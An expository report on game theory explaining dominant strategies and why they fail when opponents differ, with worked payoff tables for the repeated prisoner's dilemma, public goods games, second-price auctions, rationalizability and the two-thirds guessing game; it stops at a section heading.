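# Dominant strategies when opponents differ: why no single strategy may be best against every type of player

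## Games, types of player and three meanings of "best"

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it to analyse price wars, animal contests, auctions and card games. One of its simplest ideas is the dominant strategy, a way of playing that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict their choices.

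Many games have no such strategy. In poker, bluffing makes money against timid opponents but loses it against those who call every bet. The best way to play then depends on the types of opponent and how common each is, and game theorists have developed several weaker standards for judging a strategy.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

Two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with this example, the stag hunt, which is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

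The hunters are the players. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. Here a plan is a single choice, stag or hare, but a strategy for chess must specify a move for every position that could arise. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A share of the stag is worth 2, a hare 1, and going home with nothing 0. A payoff table shows the payoffs for each combination of the players' strategies. In the table below, each entry is the payoff to the hunter whose choice labels the row.

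| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 2 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 1 | 1 |

Players may also randomise. A hunter who tosses a fair coin to choose between stag and hare is using a mixed strategy. If the other hunter goes for the stag 80% of the time, the coin-tosser's expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3.

A best response is a strategy that no alternative beats against a given opponent or mix of opponents. The coin toss is not a best response to a partner who hunts stag 80% of the time, because always hunting stag would earn 1.6 on average. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 2*p* on average and hunting hare earns 1, so stag is the best response when *p* is above one half and hare is the best response when it is below.

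A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two stag hunters are in equilibrium, and so are two hare hunters. Both hare hunters would prefer the stag, but one who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, each of two players shows a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the loser would have gained by switching, so in equilibrium both players choose at random, showing heads half the time. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Equilibrium is a weaker standard than dominance because it gives a player a reason to keep to a strategy only as long as the others keep to theirs.

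An opponent type is a fixed way of playing that an opponent may have. In the stag hunt, for example, one type of hunter always chases hares and another always waits for the stag. The best response to either type is to hunt the same animal, so the game has no dominant strategy. A hunter who does not know the partner's type can only weigh how likely each type is.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

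Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the Rand Corporation after the Second World War, usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues in 1950 to play it a hundred times in succession. The story about two prisoners came later, from Albert Tucker. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, and the row player's payoffs are these:

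| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher in both columns (5 against 3, and 1 against 0), so it is the dominant strategy in a single round. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) note in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* that the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most common in the literature. Most authors also require that steady cooperation give each player more than taking turns exploiting each other, and with these values it does, at 3 a round against an average of 2.5.

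In the repeated (or "iterated") prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round and remember earlier moves, so a player can answer a defection with a later one. How well this threat deters defection depends on how the match ends. If both players know which round is the last, neither has to fear retaliation for defecting in it, so both defect. Their moves in the round before then cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash pointed out the difference between fixed and open-ended repetition in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

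To keep the end of a match open, theorists assume that after every round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Round *n* then takes place with probability δ^(*n*−1), and adding these probabilities over all rounds gives an expected match length of 1/(1 − δ), as *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) sets out for a different repeated game. With δ = 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, but one in ten stops after the first round and about one in eight runs past twenty. In every round, the players can expect nine more to follow, so they never reach a round that they know is the last.

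### Four strategies and what they earn

A strategy for the repeated game must specify a move for every possible history of play, so the number of strategies is enormous. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an early simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which players remembered only the last three rounds. Even with that limit, there were 2^70 possible strategies, more than a billion trillion.

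Four simple strategies appear throughout the literature. Always Defect and Always Cooperate make the same move in every round. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round. Grim is among the oldest, since Nash described it in his comments on the 1950 experiment.

With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the expected total for the row player over a whole match is:

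| | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 10 | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for Tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When Always Defect plays Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat cooperates in round one, so the defector gets 5. From round two onwards Tit for Tat copies the previous defection, so both players defect and each gets 1 a round. The expected number of rounds after the first is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the defector's expected total is 5 + 9 = 14. Tit for Tat gets 0 in the first round and the same 9 afterwards, which gives the 9 in its own row.

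Tit for Tat and Grim have identical rows here. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) therefore treats the two as interchangeable in populations where the only other strategy is Always Defect. Their payoffs can differ against other opponents. Suppose an opponent defects in round one and cooperates in every later round, whatever happens. Tit for Tat loses the first round, gets 5 in the second by retaliating, and then settles into mutual cooperation, for an expected total of 28.8. Grim keeps defecting and gets 5 in every round after the first, for an expected total of 45.

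Many authors give averages per round instead of totals. Dividing the table by ten gives Always Defect 1.4 a round against Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat 0.9. Others let the match run forever and ignore discounting, as *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) does. The one round in which Tit for Tat is exploited then has no effect on the average, and both players get 1. A reader comparing results across papers has to check which convention each one uses, because Tit for Tat appears to lose slightly to a defector under the first and to draw under the second.

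### Three meanings of "dominant"

Writers on these games call a strategy "dominant" in three different senses: it is the best choice against every opponent, it finishes first in a particular tournament, or it takes over a population. A strategy can be dominant in one sense but not in the others.

The formal meaning of "best" is best against every opponent, and the rest of this report uses "dominant strategy" in that sense. The term compares a player's own options with one another, not the player's payoff with the opponent's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that standard game theory has no use for comparisons between different players' payoffs. A dominant strategy therefore need not put its user ahead of the opponent. Two players who both defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma are both playing their dominant strategy, and they tie. A dominant strategy can also leave its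 user behind. If a beekeeper earns 2 by placing hives beside an orchard and 1 by placing them elsewhere, whatever the orchard's owner does, then placing them beside the orchard is the beekeeper's dominant strategy. If the bees also add 5 to the owner's harvest, that strategy leaves the owner with the larger gain.

A strategy that outscores its opponents is not necessarily dominant either. Always Defect never finishes a match behind its opponent, because in each round it either gets 5 points to the opponent's 0 or both get 1 point each. But against Tit for Tat it earns 14 points, where a cooperative strategy would have earned 30.

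In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) use "dominant" to mean finishing first in a tournament. They used computer search to tune strategies against a collection of more than 170 others, and the tuned strategies had the highest average scores. Always Defect was one of the two strategies that won the most individual matches, but it ranked far from the top by average score. Which strategy finishes first depends on the strategies entered and the tournament's rules.

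Tournament rules can change which strategy wins, even when the strategies and payoffs stay the same. In a round-robin tournament, every strategy plays every other. If the four strategies in the payoff table also play copies of themselves, as strategies did in Axelrod's tournaments, Tit for Tat and Grim share first place with 99 points, Always Cooperate has 90 and Always Defect comes last with 88. Without the matches between copies, which Glynatsi and colleagues leave out of their standard tournaments, Always Defect wins with 78, Tit for Tat and Grim have 69, and Always Cooperate has 60. In a field of two hundred strategies, a single match against a copy would matter far less, but the composition of the field would still matter.

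Biologists and others who study evolving populations often judge a strategy by whether it takes over. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a dominant strategy as one that eventually takes over a population, or stays frequent in it once the population has settled. Such a strategy may never outscore an opponent. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied what they call generous strategies, which punish defection only mildly. Over a long match, a generous player either shares the full reward of mutual cooperation with the opponent or scores less than the opponent. Generous strategies nonetheless dominated in all but the smallest of their model populations.

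The two facts are compatible because a strategy's success in a population depends on what it earns against everyone present, including copies of itself. In a population made up almost entirely of Tit for Tat players, each side earns 30 in a typical match. A lone defector beats every opponent 14 to 9, but its 14 a match is far less than the 30 that the Tit for Tat players usually earn against each other.

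### One opponent at a time, or several at once

Every total in the payoff table comes from a match between two players. Someone who meets many opponents in separate matches can treat each according to its type, and retaliating against one does not affect the others. At a poker table or in a market with several sellers, however, one bet or price affects everyone at once.

Suppose a player faces a Tit for Tat opponent and an Always Defect opponent. In separate matches, the best plan is to cooperate with Tit for Tat, earning 30, and defect against Always Defect, earning 10, for a total of 40. Now suppose the player must make a single move each round that applies to both opponents, while each opponent responds only to that player and the payoffs from the two pairings are added. Cooperating throughout earns 30, all of it from Tit for Tat. Defecting throughout earns 14 from Tit for Tat and 10 from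 Always Defect, for a total of 24. The best plan is to defect and cooperate in alternate rounds, which earns about 31.6, even though it is a poor response to either opponent alone.

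## Dominant strategies, and when differences among opponents do not matter

A player who must make a single move against Tit for Tat and Always Defect at once needs to know that both are present before choosing a strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the player doesn't need to know the opponent's type, because defecting gives a higher payoff whether the opponent is generous, hostile or choosing at random. Some games with many players also have a dominant strategy, including a standard model of paying for shared benefits and one type of auction.

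### Strict and weak dominance

Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy *s* when the opponents choose *t*. With several opponents, *t* lists one choice for each of them. Strategy *s* strictly dominates strategy *s*′ if

*u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*s*′, *t*) for every *t*.

In words, *s* pays more than *s*′ whatever the opponents do. Strategy *s* weakly dominates *s*′ if

*u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *t*) for every *t*, with > for at least one *t*.

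A strategy *s* weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. A strategy is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates every alternative, and weakly dominant if it weakly dominates them all. Defecting is strictly dominant in one round of the prisoner's dilemma. If two defectors got 0 each instead of 1, defecting would be only weakly dominant, because against a defector it would do no better than cooperating.

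A game can have a dominated strategy without having a dominant one. Suppose rock, paper, scissors had a fourth option, forfeiting, and that a player who forfeited always lost 2 points, while an ordinary loser lost 1. Rock, paper and scissors would each strictly dominate forfeiting, but none of the three would dominate another.

A dominant strategy is a best response to every mix of opponent types. If the opponents choose *t* with probability *p*(*t*), the expected payoff of *s* is the sum of *p*(*t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*) over all their choices. When *s* is dominant, each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term for any alternative, so the total is too. Conversely, a strategy that is a best response to every mix must do at least as well as every alternative against each *t*, because a mix can put probability 1 on a single *t*.

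If an opponent cooperates with probability *q* in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* on average, and cooperating earns 3*q*. The difference, 1 + *q*, is always positive. A player who knew *q* could predict their average payoff but would still defect. This argument assumes that the player's move does not affect the opponent's. In repeated play, an opponent can respond to a defection in later rounds, so defecting in every round is no longer dominant.

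### Keeping money in a public goods game

Four people each receive 20 tokens and decide, without seeing the others' decisions, how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes *g* tokens to a pot that totals *G* ends with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*. Contributing one more token costs the player 1 and brings back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do.

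The table shows a player's payoff for keeping or giving all 20 tokens, depending on how many of the other three give all of theirs while the rest give nothing.

| Others who give everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Give everything | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

Keeping everything earns 12 more tokens than giving everything in every column, so it is strictly dominant, and a player who cares only about tokens needs no information about the other three. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the group does badly when everyone follows the dominant strategy. Each token given produces 1.6 for the group, so four players who give everything end with 32 each, while four who keep everything end with 20.

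In many experiments with games like this, subjects typically contribute around 40% of their tokens. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked subjects in a one-round game how much they would give for each average contribution the others might make. They classified a third of the subjects as free riders and half as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Since the subjects stated a contribution for each case, uncertainty about what the others would do cannot explain why they gave.

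Tokens may not capture what the players want. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, most explanations of giving rely on social preferences, meaning that people care about others' outcomes or conduct as well as their own income. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) provides separate evidence for this view. Its subjects paid to punish free riders even though punishing brought them no material benefit, and they punished more heavily the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

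Suppose a player feels bad about giving less than the others' average, and each token of shortfall feels as bad as losing 0.8. Below the average, giving another token costs 0.6 in money but removes 0.8 of discomfort, so the player is better off giving it. Above the average, giving more only costs money. This player's best response is to match the others' average, so "keep everything" is no longer dominant once the payoffs include the discomfort. The player now has to guess whether the group contains free riders or generous people, which a player who cared only about money could ignore.

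Some giving is probably a mistake. In *Conditional Cooperation*, Gächter (2007) attributes the usual fall in contributions over repeated play partly to errors. We cannot tell from contributions alone whether a person misunderstood the game or had other goals.

### Bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the object but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 50 to a bidder, and nothing the rivals know would change that. The bidder's profit from three possible bids depends on the highest rival bid as follows.

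| Highest rival bid | Bid 40 | Bid 50 | Bid 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. Suppose the object is worth 50 to her. Bidding 40 instead of 50 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 40 and 50, in which case she misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 60 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, in which case she wins at a loss. The same reasoning applies to every other bid, so bidding her true value is a dominant strategy. It is only weakly dominant, because all three bids earn the same when the highest rival bid is below 40 or above 60.

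A dominant strategy in an auction is best however many rivals there are, and whether they are cautious, reckless or bidding at random. An ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays the winning bid, has no dominant strategy. Bidding the item's full value to the bidder never makes a profit, and the best lower bid depends on the rivals. If the highest rival bid is 30, a bidder would like to offer 31, and if it is 45, to offer 46, so the bidder has to predict what the rivals will bid.

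Laboratory bidders often don't follow the dominant strategy of bidding their value. In second-price auctions that the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin ran in the early 1990s, most bids were above the bidder's value. Overbidding is an easy mistake to keep making, because someone who values the item at 50 and bids 60 loses money only when the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60.

Preferences that the money payoffs leave out could also produce overbidding. If winning itself gives the bidder pleasure worth 5, the object is worth 55 to that person, and bidding 55 is the dominant strategy. A spiteful bidder, however, has to think about the rivals. The second-highest bid sets the price, so a bidder who expects to lose and dislikes the winner has a reason to bid higher, but how much higher depends on the winner's likely bid.

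### Dominance by a mixed strategy

A single alternative may fail to dominate a strategy when a random mixture of alternatives does. Dean (2017), in *Rationalizability*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 2 |

Neither Top nor Bottom dominates Middle, because Top does worse than Middle against Right and Bottom does worse than Middle against Left. But tossing a fair coin to choose between Top and Bottom strictly dominates Middle, because it earns 0.5 on average against either Left or Right, while Middle earns 0.

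If the payoff from Middle rises to 1 in both columns, Middle is still not the best choice against an opponent who always plays Left, where Top earns 2, or against one who always plays Right, where Bottom earns 2. But Middle is best when the player thinks the probability of Left is between one third and two thirds. If the two types are equally likely, for example, Top and Bottom each earn only 0.5 on average. A player who rejected every strategy that was not best against some single type would wrongly reject Middle.

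### Strategies that are best for some belief

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently published answers to the question of when a strategy such as Middle is worth considering at all, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Both papers deal with a player's beliefs, meaning the probabilities the player assigns to what the opponents will do. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce proved that a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it. Being dominant is a stricter condition, because a dominant strategy must be a best response to every belief.

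One direction of the result is immediate, because no belief can make *s* best if another strategy always gives a higher payoff. For the other direction, imagine a contest in which the player chooses a strategy, possibly mixed, an adversary chooses what the opponents do, and the player's score is the chosen strategy's payoff minus that of *s*. If *s* is never a best response, the player can get a positive score against any probabilities the adversary announces in advance. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that a single mixed strategy gets a positive score whatever the adversary does, so that strategy strictly dominates *s*.

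With three or more players, the adversary must be free to choose correlated beliefs, which assign probabilities to combinations of the opponents' choices and allow one opponent's choice to be linked to another's. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain that the equivalence can fail if players must treat each opponent's choice as independent of the others'.

A bet on the two hunters from the stag hunt shows how. A third person, the bettor, picks one of four options:

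| | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | They hunt different animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on two stags | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on two hares | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Bet on a match | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Don't bet | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the bettor treats the hunters' choices as independent, the bet on a match is never best. It earns at least as much as not betting only if the hunters match at least 75% of the time, and independent hunters match that often only when both strongly favour the same animal. If each hunts stag with probability 0.86, for example, the bet on a match is worth about 3.04, but the bet on two stags is worth about 5.2.

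Yet no strategy strictly dominates the bet on a match. Suppose the bettor thinks the hunters come from the same village, where either everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare, with equal probability. The bet on a match then earns 4 for certain, each bet on one animal earns 3.5 on average, and not betting earns 3.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, ruled out beliefs that correlate the opponents' choices, arguing that players who choose separately make independent choices by definition. Hillas and Kohlberg answer that a player's uncertainty about the others can be correlated even when their choices are not. The bettor may know that the hunters never communicate but not know how people in general play the stag hunt, so seeing one hunter go after a stag would be evidence about the other. Hillas and Kohlberg seem right about opponents drawn from a common population, whose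 types often have a common source.

### Deleting strategies in rounds

Bernheim and Pearce also asked whether the belief supporting a strategy is reasonable. Players who know that their opponents are rational should not expect an opponent to use a strategy that is never a best response. Ruling out those strategies may leave some of a player's own strategies without a belief to support them, and the opponents can reason the same way. Strategies that survive every round of this reasoning are called rationalizable. With two players, or with more players whose beliefs about their opponents' choices can be correlated, these are the strategies left after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones.

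Only defecting is rationalizable in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, while both heads and tails are rationalizable in matching pennies. Dean shows how a player, Anne, can justify heads when she wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Anne expects Bob to show heads because she thinks he expects tails from her. She can explain that expectation by supposing he thinks she expects tails from him, and the chain can continue forever. Rationalizability allows much more than Nash equilibrium does because it does not require anyone's beliefs to be correct. Bernheim held that rationality alone could not rule out any more strategies, and that doing so required an additional assumption about how people form expectations.

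Deleting weakly dominated strategies is less reliable, because the result can depend on the order of deletion. In the game below, each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. Deleting Top first makes Right weakly dominant for the column player, and the row player gets 2. Deleting Bottom first makes Left weakly dominant instead, and the row player gets 1. In games with finitely many strategies, the order of deletion does not affect which strategies remain if only strictly dominated ones are deleted. Playing a weakly dominated strategy is not necessarily irrational, because a player who is certain that the opponents will avoid certain choices may lose nothing by it.

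### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The economist Hervé Moulin used it in a 1986 textbook to illustrate repeated deletion of dominated strategies. He had found it in the French magazine *La Recherche*, which had used it as a tie-breaker in a quiz.

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target, two-thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7. Guessing 66.7 therefore weakly dominates any higher guess. The dominance is weak because both guesses may lose. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and guesses above 44.4 can be deleted too. After *n* rounds of deletion, the highest surviving guess is 100 × (2/3)^*n*. It falls below 1 after twelve rounds, and only 0 survives every round.

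Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but 0 is not a dominant strategy. If the others average 30, the best guess is about 20, and a player who guesses 0 is likely to lose. A player can rule out guesses above 66.7 without assuming anything about the others. Ruling out guesses above 44.4 requires confidence that the others have ruled out guesses above 66.7, and each further round requires confidence in longer chains of reasoning by everyone else.

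Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tried the game on students in Bonn, in groups of 15 to 18. None of them chose 0 in the first round, and the average was 36.7. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared contests in three newspapers and magazines, which had 7,900 entrants in total. *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Øvlisen, 2009) covers the largest contest, in which Øvlisen and Jean-Robert Tyran invited visitors to the website of the Danish newspaper *Politiken* to play, and 19,196 people did. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, on the news site ChessBase, reported a similar contest.

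| Players | Number | Average guess | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Bonn | 15–18 per group | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| Readers of the *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Readers of *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Visitors to *Politiken*'s website (Denmark) | 19,196 | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| Chess players | about 6,000 | 32.2 | 21.5 |

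The rules differed slightly. The *Financial Times* accepted only whole numbers, and *Expansión* set the minimum at 1. A guess of 0 would have lost in every contest, and a guess that won in one would have lost in most of the others. Only about 2% of the Danish players chose 0. The chess players, though practiced at thinking ahead, came no closer to 0 than the Danes did.

### Levels of reasoning

In the three newspaper and magazine contests, guesses bunched around 33 and 22, as well as at 0 or 1. Nagel explained the bunching by sorting players into levels of reasoning. A Level-0 player picks arbitrarily, so Level-0 guesses average 50. A Level-1 player gives the best response to Level-0 players, which is two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A Level-2 player gives the best response to Level-1 players, 22.2, and a Level-3 player gives the best response to Level-2 players, 14.8.

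These figures differ from the limits produced by deletion. Two rounds of deletion rule out guesses above 44.4 but do not determine which of the remaining numbers to pick. Level-2 reasoning leads to one number because it starts from a specific assumption about how unthinking people play. That assumption may be wrong, and a player gains nothing by reasoning more than one step further than the others do. Against a field of Level-1 players, the Level-2 guess of 22.2 is right, while the Level-3 guess of 14.8 is too low.

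Failing to choose 0 could mean that players cannot work out the solution, or that they can but expect others not to. About a year after their first contest, Øvlisen and Tyran separated these explanations by pairing 1,520 of the same players with a computer that picked a number at random. With only two numbers, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower one, so the lower number wins. Choosing 0 is therefore weakly dominant, and players can see this without predicting the opponent's choice. Yet fewer than 12% chose 0, and the average guess was 27.8. Unlike a public goods game, a contest against a computer gives little scope for generosity or spite, so most of these guesses look like errors. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, since Øvlisen and Tyran expected many more correct answers if they had told players that the lower number wins.

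The 175 players who chose 0 against the computer had averaged about 19 in the original contest, compared with 33.5 for the other players in this treatment. Only two of them had chosen 0 then. The other 173 had seen that 0 would not beat other people, although they tended to guess below the winning 21.6, apparently because they overestimated how carefully others would reason.

Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* faced the same problem. Nagel and colleagues sampled 50 entrants whose comments described the full chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 guessed between 0 and 1, and the other 29 deliberately guessed higher. To win, entrants who understood the equilibrium also had to judge correctly how far everyone else would follow that reasoning.

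The best guess also fell as the Danish players gained experience. After being told the earlier average, 1,625 of them played the ordinary game again. Their average fell to 21.7 and the target to 14.4, so the previous winning number of 21.6 would have lost.

A player who knows little about the opponents might look for a rule that works against many kinds. Spiliopoulous and Hertwig (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information*, compared ten decision rules in simulated games while varying how common each rule was among the opponents. Level-1 reasoning, which assumes that opponents choose at random, remained competitive across a wide range of populations. Choosing a Nash equilibrium did well mainly when most opponents did the same. But level-1 reasoning is not safe in every game. The level-1 guess of 33.3 would have been too high in all six contests in the table above.

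Some *Spektrum* readers did without a theory by trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes before entering. Half of the 21 who reported doing so guessed between 12 and 17, compared with only 14% of all entrants. The winning number was 14.7.

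## Why the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no dominant strategy

Defecting is no longer dominant once the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, because the opponent can respond to the first move. Two opponents are enough to prove that no other strategy is dominant either. With the usual payoffs and δ at 0.9, the argument runs as follows:

1. A dominant strategy is a best response to every possible opponent.
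2. Every best response to Always Defect defects in round one.
3. Every best response to Grim cooperates in round one.
4. A player picks the first move before seeing anything the opponent does, so no strategy can open one way against Always Defect and another way against Grim.

It follows that no strategy is a best response to both.

The first premise is the definition of dominance. The second holds because Always Defect never reacts to anything, so a player who cooperates loses a point in that round and gains nothing later. Defecting throughout earns 10, and cooperating only in round one earns 9. The third holds because a player who opens with a defection against Grim can earn at most 14, by continuing to defect, while cooperating throughout earns 30.

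The fourth premise also holds for strategies that randomise. A player who cooperates in round one with probability *x* falls short of the best possible total by at least *x* points against Always Defect and by at least 16(1 − *x*) points against Grim. The first loss can be zero only if *x* is 0 and the second only if *x* is 1, so no value of *x* eliminates both.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used the same two opponents, calling Grim "permanent retaliation". His Proposition 1 is that if the future matters enough, there is "no best strategy independent of the strategy used by the other player". He contrasted this with chess, where the players' interests are completely opposed and a master can safely plan for the reply he fears most. Someone who plans that way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma will always defect. This guarantees at least 10 points, which is the most any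 strategy can guarantee and one more than Grim guarantees. But against Grim, always defecting scores 16 points less than playing Grim.

### How likely another round has to be

Axelrod's proposition applies only if δ is high enough. Defecting against Grim gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation scores higher when that number is above 1, or when δ is above one half.

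For other payoffs, write *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating with Grim is better than defecting if

*R*/(1 − δ) > *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Axelrod's version of δ covers impatience as well as the chance that the match ends. Two players who are certain to meet again, but who value each round 40% as much as the one before, are in the same position as players with a continuation probability of 0.4.

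When δ is below one half, Always Defect is a best response both to itself and to Grim, so that pair no longer rules out a dominant strategy, but other pairs do. For example, δ could be 0.4 and the opponent either Grim or Tit for Tat. The best plan against Grim is to defect throughout, which earns about 5.67. The best plan against Tit for Tat is to alternate, defecting first and then cooperating, which earns about 5.95, because one cooperative move is enough to make Tit for Tat cooperate again. Both opponents cooperate in round one, so a player who has just defected cannot tell whether to cooperate or defect in round two. This pair rules out a dominant strategy whenever δ is between one quarter and two thirds.

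A more unusual opponent lowers the limit on δ a little further. This opponent defects in round one, then cooperates forever if the player cooperated in that round and defects forever if not. Cooperating in round one loses the player 1 point but gains 4 extra points in each later round, so it is the better choice when δ is above one fifth. Against Always Defect, it is always the worse choice.

Always Defect is dominant when δ is one fifth or less. Cooperating in any round earns at least 1 point less than defecting in that round. Always Defect earns at least 1 point in each later round and no strategy can earn more than 5, so cooperation can gain at most 4 points per later round. When δ is one fifth, a match lasts 1.25 rounds on average. The player can therefore expect only a quarter of a later round, so the expected gain is at most 1 point, which is no more than the loss.

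### Matches of known length

Even a two-round match has no dominant strategy. Against Always Defect, defecting twice earns 2, while cooperating first earns at most 1. Against Tit for Tat, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting first earns at most 5 + 1 = 6.

Backward induction still leads to defecting in both rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mutual defection throughout as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a match of known length, meaning the only outcome in which the players' strategies remain best responses to each other from every point the match could reach. This is consistent with there being no dominant strategy, because backward induction relies on ruling out some opponents, including Tit for Tat, much as strategies are deleted in the guessing game. Cooperating in the last round is weakly dominated, and if nobody does it, defecting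 in the first round is best against every remaining opponent.

So the recommendation depends on the player's confidence that the opponent won't cooperate in the last round. Suppose the opponent plays Tit for Tat with probability *p* and Always Defect otherwise. Over two rounds, cooperating first earns 1 + 7*p* on average and defecting first earns 2 + 4*p*, so cooperating is better if *p* is above one third. Over ten rounds, with Grim in place of Tit for Tat, cooperating until the last round is better than defecting throughout if *p* is above one in nineteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even a player who is certain of the opponent's rationality may have reason to cooperate, if the opponent might suspect otherwise. In practice, people play long matches of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

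Limited memory can also undermine backward induction. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program with too few internal states to count the rounds may be unable to identify the last one, and then strategies other than constant defection can be in equilibrium.

### The general condition

The same reasoning applies to any game. Let *t* be a profile of strategies, one for each opponent, and let *B*(*t*) be the set of best responses to it. A strategy is dominant exactly when it belongs to *B*(*t*) for every *t*. A game therefore has no dominant strategy if two profiles have no best response in common.

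Dominance can fail even without repetition. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The first decides today whether to help the neighbour with the harvest, and the neighbour decides tomorrow whether to return the help. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, helping is best when the neighbour copies the first farmer's choice (a payoff of 3 rather than 1), and refusing is best when the neighbour never helps (1 rather than 0), so the first farmer has no dominant strategy. The neighbour has a weakly dominant strategy, which is to refuse in every case, because the first farmer can't respond.

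### How much depends on Grim

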